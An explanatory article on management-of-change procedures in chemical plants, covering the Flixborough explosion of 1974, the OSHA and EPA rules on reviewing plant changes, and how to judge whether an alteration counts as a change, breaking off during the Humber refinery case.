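# Management of change procedures in chemical process safety

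## The Flixborough explosion and the start of change review

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing, approving and recording an alteration to a hazardous plant before anyone makes it. Suppose a refinery pump wears out and the storeroom holds only a slightly more powerful model. A fitter can install it in an afternoon, and it will run well. But the vessel downstream has a relief valve, which opens to let off excess pressure, and designers sized it for the old pump. The new pump may push liquid in faster than the valve can let it out. Under an MOC procedure, the fitter's supervisor has to describe the swap in writing, and someone who understands the relief system has to review it, before the work starts.

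A small alteration can make a well-designed plant unsafe because the designers chose its parts to suit one another. They checked the limits of each pipe, support and valve against the conditions that the parts around it could impose. After an alteration, some of the checks on file are no longer valid, and the cost of the job is a poor guide to which ones. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, warns in *Plant modification / Change procedures* that the effects may appear in parts of the plant far from the alteration. The altered plant may also run for weeks in ordinary conditions, then fail the first time its pressure and temperature approach the top of their range. That is roughly what happened at Flixborough in 1974, and change review in the chemical industry largely descends from that accident.

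### The cracked reactor

Nypro (UK) made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon, at its Flixborough works beside the River Trent near Scunthorpe, in the east of England. Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board jointly owned the company. After the explosion, the government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which sat for 70 days, heard 173 witnesses and published its findings as *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

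From 1972, the first step of the process was to blow air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors. Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C in the open air, but the reactors kept it liquid at 155°C under a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², so a large leak would turn to vapour almost at once. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed between them by gravity through short pipes 28 inches across. Each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that lets pipework stretch and shrink as it heats and cools.

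Staff had dealt with earlier small leaks by spraying water on them. *Flixborough* (Carver, Manton and colleagues, 2023) reports one such leak at the seal around Reactor 5's stirrer, where workers poured water over the vessel to condense the escaping vapour. They used the plant's cooling water because it was at hand. The water contained nitrates, which can crack mild steel under stress, and the reactor shells were 13 mm mild steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Carver and colleagues consider the spraying a process change that should have been reviewed.

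Pouring water on a leak hardly looks like altering a plant, so it is easy to see why it did not prompt a review. It is also uncertain whether a review would have caught the danger. The chemical engineer Mundy raises this doubt in *Flixborough 50 Years On* and thinks the review might have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes.

The Court attributed the crack that followed to the nitrates, based on evidence from the metallurgists who examined it. This cause is less certain than the Court supposed. According to Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on*, HSE advised in 1976 that nitrates crack mild steel only in areas under abnormal stress. The crack could therefore have begun for some other reason and acquired signs of nitrate damage as it spread through the wetted steel.

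On the evening of 27 March 1974, workers found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The next morning the plant manager inspected the reactor and found a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart the plant with the other five reactors.

The Court found that nobody at that meeting regarded the bypass as more than "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that its two ends would be at different heights. Only the engineer for that area of the works worried seriously about restarting before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the other five reactors. The discussion was mostly about resuming production as quickly as possible.

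Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, was the person best placed to object, but he had resigned early in the year and the company had not yet replaced him. A colleague with a junior qualification in electrical engineering was coordinating the department, a job the Court thought Nypro should never have asked him to do. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers.

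Nypro knew about this weakness and had told its engineers that they could call on a senior engineer from a subsidiary of the Coal Board. But Turney notes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that no one contacted this engineer during the work. The engineer told the Court that he would have kept the plant shut until somebody had inspected the other reactors and found the cause of the crack.

### A pipe drawn in chalk

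The openings at either end were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site measured 20 inches. The engineers calculated that it could carry the flow and that, as a simple straight pipe, it could hold the working pressure. They did no other calculations. Because of the step between the reactors, the pipe could not be straight. The workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg with an angled joint at each bend, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

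Fitters bolted the dog-leg between the two existing bellows and rested the assembly on scaffold poles. The poles could carry its weight during the fitting, but nothing stopped the pipe from moving sideways or held it down once it was under pressure. The area engineer had sketched proper supports, fixed to the base of the reactors, but he did not insist on them and nobody built them. The welding was good, and the Court did not blame the men who did it.

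No one consulted the British Standard for this kind of pipework or the bellows manufacturer's guide. The guide stated explicitly that two bellows must not sit out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support. The Court thought that anyone who had read the guide would have seen that the assembly was unsafe.

The team tested the new pipe by filling the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² and looking for leaks. The plant's safety valves would not open until 11 kg/cm², so the pressure could legitimately rise above the level tested. The British Standard called for a test with water at 1.3 times the "design pressure". The Court complained that this phrase was ambiguous, but either reading gives a test pressure above the safety valve setting. The figure is about 11.4 kg/cm² if "design pressure" means the working pressure, and 14.3 if it means the safety valve setting. The Court judged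 that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, four days after the meeting.

### The calculation nobody did

The missing calculation is short. Let *P* be the pressure inside the bellows and *A* their effective cross-sectional area. The pressure pushes on each end of the bypass with a force, or thrust, of

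*thrust = P × A*

In ordinary pipework the steel wall carries this force in tension, but a bellows cannot because it has to be flexible. The Department of Employment report gives the thrust as about 38 tonnes at the working pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². That implies an area of about 4,300 cm², or a circle about 29 inches across, which fits a bellows with a 28-inch bore.

Had the two ends been level, the thrusts would have met head-on and merely squeezed the pipe. But they acted along parallel lines at different heights. Call the difference in height 2*e*. Two equal and opposite forces that far apart try to rotate whatever lies between them, with a turning moment of

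*turning moment = P × A × 2e*

If the offset was one 14-inch step of the chain, or 0.36 metres, this comes to about 13.5 tonne-metres, much the same as hanging a loaded lorry from the end of a metre-long bar. (Later accounts, Turney's among them, sometimes give the 38 tonnes as the turning moment. It is the thrust.)

Something had to resist that rotation. With no anchors on the pipe, the only candidates were the bellows, which had to push back sideways. If the centres of the two bellows are 2*L* apart, the sideways force *F* on each must satisfy *F* × 2*L* = *P* × *A* × 2*e*, and therefore

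*F = P × A × e / L*

The Court put *F* at about 2.8 tonnes. That is small compared with 38 tonnes, but engineers do not expect bellows in normal service to bear any sideways force. The force also bends the pipe, most severely at the angled joints. For a joint at a distance *l* from the nearest bellows, the bending moment is *F* × *l*, or *P* × *A* × *e* × *l* / *L*. The assembly could therefore fail if the bellows suddenly and permanently distorted, which the investigators called squirming, or if the pipe folded at a joint like a jack-knife.

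Doing this arithmetic would have shown that the bypass needed anchoring, but not the pressure at which it would fail. The Court conceded that nobody in 1974 knew enough to estimate that pressure reliably, so investigators built a replica on the site and tested it. Its bellows squirmed at 9.8 kg/cm² but did not burst until 14.6 kg/cm². The higher figure was awkward because the safety valves should have kept the pressure below it.

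David Newland, a professor at the University of Sheffield, explained the missing step, which was how squirming bellows could make the pipe fold. When a bellows squirms, its volume grows, and the vapour behind it does work on the pipe and sets it swinging. With soft bellows, like those on the replica, the swing may stop. Stiffer bellows squirm only at a higher pressure, and the pipe's momentum is then more likely to keep it swinging until it folds and tears the bellows off. For the bypass as the Court reconstructed it, at 150°C, the probability that a squirm would end this way was low at 9.3 kg/cm², about even at 9.9 and high at 10.6, all of which are below the safety valve setting.

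### 1 June 1974

The bypass ran without trouble for two months, though one witness noticed that the pipe seemed to lift slightly off its poles under pressure. On 29 May Nypro shut the plant to repair a leak elsewhere, and the restart began early on Saturday 1 June. Nitrogen was in short supply, and venting excess pressure released some of it, so operators had a reason to vent as little as possible. During the morning, while Reactors 4 and 6 were still well below working temperature, the pressure rose to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before a technician vented it.

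The Court thought that the pressure probably reached about the same level in the afternoon, this time with the reactors hot. These conditions were harsher than any the bypass had been exposed to before, but within the range that careful operators could be expected to allow. No one can now establish what happened on that shift, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments and their records.

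The vapour cloud exploded at about 4.53 pm with a force the Court estimated at 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and injured another 36 on the site. It also damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. Many more people would have been on the site on an ordinary working day.

### What the Court concluded

The Court traced the disaster to a change made to a well designed plant, "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that firms design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also wanted a person whom the authorities recognised as competent to examine and test any pressure system holding hazardous materials after each significant modification, before the firm used it again. The firm would therefore not have been the only judge of who was fit to check its work, although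 it would not have needed a regulator to approve the change.

Turney (2014) observes in *Flixborough* that these recommendations do not cover everything a firm should consider in making a change. They address how well the firm engineers a modification but do not help it notice that it is making one. The people at the meeting of 28 March could have accepted the Court's principle in full and still gone ahead with the bypass, because they thought they were dealing with plumbing.

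Turney traces the first reference to a proper change procedure to a 1975 article, "Are your Plant Modifications Safe?", in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*. The article called for every works to have a system for checking expenditure proposals, "however small", for wrong materials and unforeseen effects on the safety systems. It also called for hazard studies of changes in operating conditions, procedures and materials. Turney believes such a system, together with the Court's engineering standards, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

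That seems right about the bypass, where checking the manufacturer's guide would have been enough. It seems less certain about the cooling water, for the reason Mundy gives. A review also depends on the competence of its reviewers, and with the works engineer gone, Nypro had nobody on site who was competent to approve the change. A procedure would have helped mainly by requiring somebody to notice this and call for outside help.

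The Court was too optimistic in thinking such a combination of errors very unlikely to recur. Turney cites later accidents caused by badly controlled changes at two British refineries, Milford Haven in 1994 and Humberside in 2001. He is also puzzled that the Court insisted there was no evidence that Nypro put production before safety, yet found that the wish to resume production had led managers to overlook a hazard. The two statements are consistent if the Court meant only that nobody knowingly put production first. If so, the case for a compulsory procedure is stronger, because good intentions did not prevent the explosion.

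### Did another pipe fail first?

The Court acknowledged a weak point in its account. The bypass had survived two months of normal running, and even on Newland's figures its collapse at the pressures likely on 1 June was improbable. John Cox, a consultant advising Nypro, proposed that an 8-inch line behind the reactors, in which investigators had found a 50-inch split, had failed first. On his theory, two loose bolts on a valve led to a leak, which caught fire and heated a bend in the pipe until it burst. The escaping cyclohexane then caused a small explosion that knocked the bypass down.

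The Court accepted that the bolts had probably been loose. It rejected the rest because the theory needed a long series of unlikely events, many of which depended on all the earlier ones. The Court compared this to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. The flame, for example, would have had to burn through the insulation on the pipe without destroying the box it came from or setting off a nearby sprinkler.

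The argument continued for decades. SOE's *Flixborough revisited*, an engineering society's account of a London conference held 33 years after the explosion, describes Cox still defending his theory against Jim Venart of the University of New Brunswick. Venart argued that the bypass failed without an outside trigger because the flow through it made it vibrate until one of the bellows tore. HSE's case summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, also leaves the question open, stating that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture.

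Ralph King, an industrial chemist, also suggested that water in the system had suddenly mixed with hot cyclohexane and flashed into steam. Turney reports that laboratory tests for HSE later produced a pressure rise of almost 4 bar in this way, enough to exceed the safety valve setting. The Independent's *Secret tests clear workers of blame for Flixborough blast* presented the tests as clearing the operators, although the Court had already done so.

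If Cox is right, the first fault was a maintenance error, and a review of the bypass would not have corrected the loose bolts or prevented the fire. But the Court found that the 8-inch pipe could not have released enough vapour for an explosion anywhere near the size of the main one. Most of the cyclohexane escaped through the two 28-inch openings left when the bypass fell, and Cox and Venart both blamed the bypass's design. There is therefore reason to review such a change under either theory, but the theories affect what the review should cover. A reviewer needs to check more than whether the new pipe will withstand normal operation, because it may also have to withstand a nearby fire or a pressure surge.

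If King's theory is right, another unreviewed change contributed to the explosion. Late in 1973, during an overtime ban by coal miners, Nypro had switched off the reactor stirrers to save power. Output did not fall, so it left them off. Without stirring, water can settle into a separate layer, as King's theory requires.

### The basic terms and the main bodies

A reviewer has to judge a change against the plant's process safety information, the written record of its chemicals, technology, equipment and limits. The Teamsters union describes this information in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* as the basis for understanding what can go wrong. At Flixborough it would have included the bellows guide and the safety valve setting. A process hazard analysis is a team's structured study of what can go wrong in a process and what protects against it.

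The best-known form of process hazard analysis is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team examines the plant one section at a time and considers deviations from the intended conditions, such as "no flow" or "more pressure". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what safeguards are in place. If a team had considered "more pressure" in the bypass, it would have found a safety valve set at 11 kg/cm² and no evidence that the pipe could withstand that pressure. HSE points out that a conventional HAZOP identifies hazards but does not indicate how likely they are.

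According to Turney, the British company ICI was already using HAZOP when designing new plant before 1974. But the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, acknowledges in *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005) that companies did not generally practise management of change at the time. Chemical firms therefore had a good method for examining a design on paper but mostly did not apply it to later alterations.

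Four public bodies recur in the history of these rules:

- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes and enforces workplace safety rules in the United States.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the American public and environment beyond the plant fence. In 1996 it adopted most of OSHA's process safety requirements for that purpose, as Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information* records.
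- HSE is the British counterpart of OSHA, with major chemical sites among its charges.
- The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot write rules or impose fines.

### From Flixborough to the US rule

- 1974: The Flixborough works exploded on 1 June. Britain passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, and towards the end of the year the government set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards.
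- 1975: The Court delivered its report on 11 April, and a minister presented it to the House of Commons on 12 May, as Hansard (1975) records. The *Loss Prevention Bulletin* published its call for change procedures.
- 1982: The European Community adopted the Seveso Directive on major accident hazards. Britain, following up the Advisory Committee's work, made firms notify the authorities of large stocks of hazardous substances.
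- 1985–86: After a chemical accident in West Virginia, OSHA inspected 40 plants. It concluded, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PROPOSED OSHA SAFETY REGS TARGET PROCESS PLANT PROCEDURES*, that inspectors had to examine management systems as well as the physical condition of the plant.
- 1988: Fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which led Britain to write separate rules for offshore installations.
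- 1989: An accident at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, prompted OSHA to start tightening its requirements, as Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA UNVEILS CHEMICAL PROCESS SAFETY RULES* reports.
- 1990: OSHA published a proposed rule on 17 July. Later that year Congress amended the Clean Air Act and obliged OSHA to issue a standard. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)* lists written procedures for managing change among the things that Congress required.
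- 1992: OSHA (1992) issued the final rule on 24 February, to take effect on 26 May. In its *Stay of effective date for 29 CFR 1910.119(f), (h), (j), (l)* (1992), it then held back four parts of the rule until 26 August while it considered petitions against them. Management of change, which the rule leaves to the firm itself to approve, was one of the four.

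## What US law requires before a plant is changed

The federal requirements for managing change are in paragraph (l) of OSHA's process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119 (CFR stands for Code of Federal Regulations). The paragraph has fewer than 200 words, and as of August 2026 its wording had essentially not changed since 1992. It requires employers to write and follow a procedure for managing changes, but leaves most decisions about how the procedure works to them.

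### Which plants must comply

The standard applies to any "process" that uses, stores, makes, handles or moves a highly hazardous chemical at or above a threshold quantity. For listed chemicals, the threshold depends on the danger: 100 pounds for phosgene, 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. For flammable gases, and for liquids with a flashpoint below 100°F (37.8°C), the threshold is 10,000 pounds in one location. Connected vessels count as a single process, so a firm cannot avoid the standard by dividing its stock between linked tanks.

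The flammables test would have covered the hot cyclohexane at Flixborough, but it might not have covered the same liquid in an ordinary storage tank. The standard exempts flammable liquids kept in tanks at or near atmospheric pressure if they stay below their boiling point without chilling. It also exempts most fuel that a site burns only for its own heating or vehicles, and it does not apply to retail premises, oil and gas drilling and well servicing, or remote sites that workers visit only periodically.

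A firm can legitimately avoid being covered by the standard by keeping less of a chemical on site than the threshold amount, and OSHA recommends this to small businesses. Holding less reduces the size of a possible accident, but a plant just under the threshold has no duty under paragraph (l) to review any change, however dangerous.

OSHA estimates in its *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements in the Process Safety Management* (2026) that there are about 8,970 covered establishments, with a total of 11,827 processes. The estimate is rough because OSHA started from an EPA database of hazardous sites and added percentages its staff thought reasonable for plants outside EPA's programme. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objected that the two agencies' thresholds differ too much for this method to work, and OSHA replied that it knew of no better source.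 The count omits California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had similar rules before OSHA did.

### The changes it covers

Paragraph (l) applies when an employer changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process, or changes facilities in a way that affects one. An advisory appendix to the standard gives examples, including a new catalyst, a higher production rate, an experiment, a revised computer program and an altered alarm. Operators may freely adjust pressure, temperature and flow within the plant's documented limits, but they need a review and approval before running it outside them.

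Congress asked for procedures to manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities, but did not mention operating procedures. OSHA reports in the preamble to its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), that Air Products and Chemicals wanted a modified operating procedure to receive "the same scrutiny as a piping change". OSHA thought its draft already implied this, but in response added procedures to the text to remove any doubt.

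Amoco and the American Iron and Steel Institute wanted OSHA to narrow the wording on facilities, which in the draft covered any change to a building that contained a process. The Institute pointed out that a steelworks building can be very large and that many alterations to it would not affect the process. OSHA agreed and added the words "that affect a covered process". This is sensible, but somebody has to judge whether an alteration affects the process before the review begins. The managers at Flixborough misjudged a change in much the same way when they treated the bypass as a plumbing job.

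The paragraph exempts "replacements in kind", which the draft left undefined. Johnson Wax asked for a definition and Exxon supplied one, which OSHA adopted almost word for word: "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Exxon explained that the replacement need not be the same brand and model number. A fitter may therefore install another maker's pump without a change review if it meets the specification on file. The more powerful refinery pump would need a review if it exceeded a maximum flow set in the specification, though a vague specification can leave it unclear whether a review is required.

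The list does not include staffing. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's head of enforcement, addresses how the paragraph applies when a reorganisation or staffing change could affect a covered process.

### Five matters to address first

The employer's procedure must ensure that somebody addresses five matters "prior to any change". For the refinery pump, they would work out roughly as follows:

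- The technical basis for the proposed change: why the firm wants this pump, and what flow and pressure it delivers.
- The impact of the change on safety and health: whether the relief valve downstream can still cope if the vessel overfills.
- Modifications to operating procedures: whether operators need a new limit on flow, or a new response to a high-pressure alarm.
- The necessary time period for the change: whether the pump is permanent or will stay only until the right one arrives.
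- The authorisation requirements: who has to approve the swap before the fitter starts.

OSHA received no comments on this list and adopted it with one minor editorial change. This is odd, because the list is the central part of the paragraph and companies did write in about the meaning of "facilities". The most likely explanation is that the list required little of them, since an employer has to address each matter but the standard does not specify how thoroughly.

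The appendix is more specific, suggesting that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well understood change. For a complex or significant change, it suggests a hazard evaluation, with approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Employers don't have to follow this advice, because the appendix "neither adds nor detracts from" the standard's requirements.

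### Training people and updating the records

Before start-up, the employer must inform and train the people who operate the process and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change will affect. Chevron and others thought OSHA meant only the operators. OSHA replied that contractors or maintenance workers who did not know about a change might cause an accident by doing their jobs as they always had.

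OSHA agreed to relax the training deadline. The draft rule required training before the firm implemented the change, whereas the final rule requires it before start-up of the process or the affected part. Fitters can therefore install a new pump while the operators are still learning about it. This deadline suits work done during a shutdown, but it is harder to apply when a firm changes an alarm setting on a running plant, because no start-up follows.

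If the change makes the process safety information or the operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them, partly to help whoever reviews the next change. If the refinery fits the new pump but leaves the old pump's flow on file, an engineer who later replaces the relief valve may size it for the old flow. Paragraph (l) sets no deadline for these updates, although other parts of the standard set one indirectly.

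### Checks elsewhere in the standard

One of those parts is the pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter a modified plant, the employer must confirm that:

- the construction and equipment match the design specifications;
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place;
- the firm has met the requirements of paragraph (l);
- everyone who will operate the process has completed their training.

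The first item in the pre-startup safety review would have been hard to satisfy at Flixborough, where the only drawing of the bypass was in chalk on the workshop floor. An employer must review a modification only if it is significant enough to change the process safety information. Congress had called for reviews of "all newly installed or modified equipment", which appears broader.

A new plant must also have a full process hazard analysis before it starts, whereas a modified plant need only satisfy paragraph (l). The employer must then update the hazard analysis at least every five years to match the current process. Between updates, the change review may be the only study of a new hazard. Several changes that are harmless separately may also not be examined together until the hazard analysis team next meets. The appendix advises firms to keep copies of process changes where the team can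 find them, and warns that a checklist analysis may miss the most recent changes.

Employees have a weaker role in change reviews than in hazard analyses. The employer must consult them and their representatives on the "conduct and development" of hazard analyses, but only on the "development" of the standard's other elements. Read literally, this gives employees a say in how the firm writes its change procedure, but not in whether it approves a particular change. They also have a right to see the hazard analyses and the other information the standard requires the employer to produce.

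Finally, the employer must certify at least every three years that it has evaluated its own compliance with the standard. This audit should reveal whether staff follow the change procedure. Some companies asked for five years between audits, which OSHA thought too long. OSHA agreed to drop its proposal for an audit team, so one person who knows the process is enough, and that person can be an employee. The appendix recommends somebody impartial, but the standard does not require it. The employer must document its response to each finding and keep the last two reports.

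### What the employer decides alone

Paragraph (l) does not require an employer to notify OSHA of a change, before or after making it, or to wait for approval from anyone outside the firm. OSHA reviews an employer's records only during an open investigation of that employer, so a plant could make changes for years without anyone at the agency reading its reviews.

The standard is also much less demanding about a change review than about a hazard analysis. For a hazard analysis, it lists acceptable methods, such as HAZOP, and requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including someone with experience of the process. Paragraph (l) prescribes no method or team for a change review. The employer must decide who can authorise a change, but that person needs no particular rank or qualification. The wording allows a procedure in which one shift supervisor approves everything,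 though that would be a poor procedure. It would also have allowed Nypro's stand-in coordinator, who was trained in electrical work, to approve the bypass.

The paragraph also does not expressly require a written record of each review. Employers must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process and accident investigation reports for five years, but only the appendix mentions keeping copies of changes. Most firms presumably keep written records anyway, since it would be hard to satisfy an inspector without them.

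The largest omission in paragraph (l) is that it never requires a firm to refuse a change. The firm must address the effect on safety, but the paragraph does not define an unacceptable effect. Other provisions set some limits. The employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires it to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The Flixborough bypass, built without reference to the relevant British Standard, would probably have breached both requirements. But the engineering requirement is looser than it sounds, because OSHA accepted, when discussing the same phrase in the inspection rules, that it includes a firm's own appropriate standards. Unless an inspector is on site, only the firm's own staff can apply these limits before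 the change.

### Why OSHA left so much to employers

OSHA called managing change "one of the most important and necessary aspects" of a process safety programme because many of the incidents it had reviewed, including Flixborough, had followed a change of some kind. Commenters widely supported a provision on managing change.

The provision takes this form because OSHA prefers performance-based rules, which set an aim and let the employer choose the means. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, had recommended this approach, quoting OSHA's report on its chemical plant inspections of the 1980s, in which the agency warned that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might discourage employers from doing more. The argument has some force here because changes range from a different gasket to a different chemical reaction, and any single method of review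 would be excessive for some and inadequate for others.

A United Steelworkers representative described the rule's training requirements as "voluntary and self-regulatory" and insufficient to protect workers and their communities. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers complained that the standard would require industry "to do no more than it does now". Both unions were arguing mainly for minimum training hours and specified subjects, but the complaint applies at least as well to paragraph (l). OSHA sided with the employers, who had replied that sites and workers varied too much for a fixed number of training hours.

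By OSHA's account, the law also required a safety standard to reduce a significant risk substantially, be affordable for the industry, and use the least expensive measures that would work. A requirement for outside approval would have had to pass those tests. It seems that nobody asked OSHA for one, since its discussion of paragraph (l) mentions no commenter who wanted an agency or an independent engineer to approve changes. The 1992 record therefore explains why OSHA preferred flexible rules to detailed ones, but it is poor evidence that OSHA compared approval by the firm with approval by a regulator and found the firm better.

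By OSHA's estimates, the paperwork takes employers a modest amount of time. OSHA allows a small site 18.3 hours a year to write the change procedure and keep the safety information and operating procedures up to date, and a large site 54.9 hours per process. The national total is about 565,000 hours, roughly a quarter of the 2.27 million that the Department of Labor's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) gives for the whole standard. These estimates rest on assumptions from the original rulemaking and cover paperwork, not the engineering time that a careful review takes.

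### EPA's parallel rule

Many of the same plants must also meet EPA's version of paragraph (l), 40 CFR 68.75. The requirements that EPA borrowed from OSHA apply to Program 3, the strictest of the three tiers in its accident prevention programme, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of change* (2014) states the basic duty and the matters to address in the same words as OSHA's text, except that it uses "owner or operator" for "employer" and "stationary sources" for "facilities". FindLaw gives the same wording as current in January 2025.

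EPA copied OSHA's wording so closely that it kept "safety and health" as the impact to consider and did not add the environment. A firm in the programme sends EPA a risk management plan for its site, but 68.75 does not require it to submit individual changes. EPA amended the wider programme in 2024 and proposed to revise those amendments in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

### OSHA's stalled revision

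OSHA began trying to modernise its standard on 9 December 2013 with a public request for information. It completed a review of the likely effects on small businesses in August 2016, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard*, a timetable from a process safety website. Work on a proposed rule stalled when President Trump first took office, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived*. OSHA's *Spring 2021 Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2021) shows the project back on the active list, though only at the "prerule" stage. OSHA held a public meeting about it in October 2022.

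The revision has since stalled again. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller reports in *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) that OSHA moved it to "long-term actions" in September 2025. It is still in that category in the next agenda, which Johnson's *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (2026) dates to 3 July 2026. The law firm Orr & Reno says OSHA regards such items as under development but expects to take no new regulatory action on them within 12 months.

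In late 2026 the revision is still officially open, but after 13 years OSHA has not published a proposed rule. It has updated its instructions to inspectors. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that a January 2024 directive replaced one from 1994 and that it has questions and answers on existing policy in place of the old inspection checklist. Such guidance can interpret the standard but cannot add to employers' obligations. On OSHA's timetable, paragraph (l) will keep its 1992 wording until at least the middle of 2027.

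## Deciding whether something counts as a change

The duties in paragraph (l) apply only once somebody decides that an alteration is a change. If the fitter, buyer or supervisor who first handles a job regards it as routine, nobody fills in a form, and the engineers who might have seen the danger never hear about it. Later mistakes are easier to correct. If a reviewer overlooks a hazard, a second reviewer or an auditor may notice it in the written proposal. An unrecognised alteration leaves no paperwork, so a site can have excellent records of its change reviews even when staff are making other changes without review.

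The person who has to decide whether something counts as a change often lacks the knowledge to do so. A fitter can tell whether a new part fits, but seldom knows why the designers chose the old one. California's refinery rule has a test for whether a change is "major" and UK offshore law has one for whether it is "material", but neither test helps when nobody has noticed the alteration.

### The test for replacement in kind

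To decide whether a new item is a replacement in kind under the Code of Federal Regulations, an engineer compares it with the design specification, property by property. A careful engineer also checks whether the process depends on a property that the specification leaves out. OSHA's definition does not require this check, but in most hard cases the answer depends on it.

The rule does not define "design specification", but an engineer can assemble most of one from the process safety information that OSHA's standard requires. That information includes the materials of construction, the design of the relief system, the safety systems, and the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow, composition and the like. The new item has to match the specification, which may differ from the item it replaces.

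When a fitter replaces a worn pump with another of the same make and model, the swap is almost always a replacement in kind, and the fitter can confirm this by checking the new pump against the pump's data sheet. Makers sell many pumps with a choice of impellers (the spinning wheels that drive the liquid) in the same casing, so two pumps that look identical may deliver different flows. The old pump may also have been the wrong one, in which case an exact copy is not a replacement in kind.

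Replacing a pump with one of the same rating in a different alloy is a change if the recorded materials of construction name the old alloy. This is true even if the new pump places no new demand on the downstream relief valve and its alloy generally resists corrosion better. Stainless steel, for example, resists many liquids that corrode carbon steel, but it can crack in hot water containing chlorides. If the specification reads "stainless steel or equivalent", somebody has to decide which materials are equivalent for the particular liquid, including its impurities.

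The site's piping specification gives the material, dimensions, and pressure and temperature limits for a gasket, the ring that seals a joint between two pipes. Using a new supplier is therefore not a change in itself. But if the specification gives the material only as "compressed fibre", it allows products with different binders, and a solvent may soften one binder and not another. The standard partly addresses this problem elsewhere by requiring employers to ensure that spare parts suit the process.

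Raising an alarm set point replaces nothing, and the new value differs from the one on the alarm list, so it is a change. People may argue otherwise if the new value is still below the safe operating limit. Suppose the limit is 180°C, the alarm sounds at 160°C, and after a cooling failure the temperature climbs by 2°C a minute. The operator has

*(180 − 160) / 2 = 10 minutes*

to respond. With the alarm at 172°C, the operator has only four. If it takes six minutes to restore the cooling, the alarm now comes too late, although the limit has not moved. A site can reasonably let operators adjust an alarm within a band that an earlier review approved, provided that the reviewers considered response time.

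The documents to check for an edit to control software are the written description of the control logic and the record of safety systems. The record must cover interlocks, which automatically stop equipment or block an unsafe action. Reinstalling the approved program after a computer fails is a replacement in kind, but altering an interlock is a change. Correcting a misspelt label on an operator's screen is usually trivial, but a wrong correction could send someone to the wrong valve. A supplier's security patch is harder to classify because the site may not know everything it alters.

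A new feedstock within the design range often counts as ordinary operation under the standard, because the plant stays within its documented limits for composition. But the range covers only the properties that the designers listed, so a crude oil can meet the limits for density and sulphur and still contain an acid that attacks the pipes. Gradual drift within the range can also do harm, as with the increasingly sulphurous crude that Chevron's Richmond refinery processed before its 2012 fire. At a minimum, someone should check whether the inspection schedule was based on the old feed.

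The test works best for parts that have a data sheet. It helps much less with changes in how people use existing equipment, and changes of that kind contributed to both of the following accidents.

### The water injection point at the Humber refinery

An explosion occurred at the Humber refinery, in the east of England, on 16 April 2001. HSE's *Public Report of the Fire and Explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber Refinery* traces it to a small water connection that staff had added almost 20 years earlier.

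The connection was in a unit that separated light gases. Soon after the unit started up in 1981, solid deposits began to foul the heat exchangers that cooled gas from the top of one column. After a detailed study of the fouling, the company decided to dissolve the deposits with water. Staff piped the water to an existing one-inch vent on the six-inch gas line, 670 mm before a right-angle bend. Using this vent meant little or no downtime. They fitted nothing to disperse the water, so it entered as a jet.

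The gas contained corrosive substances, but a layer of iron sulphide had formed inside the pipe and protected the steel. The water washed this layer away at the bend, and over the years corrosion thinned the wall there from 7 or 8 mm to as little as 0.3 mm.

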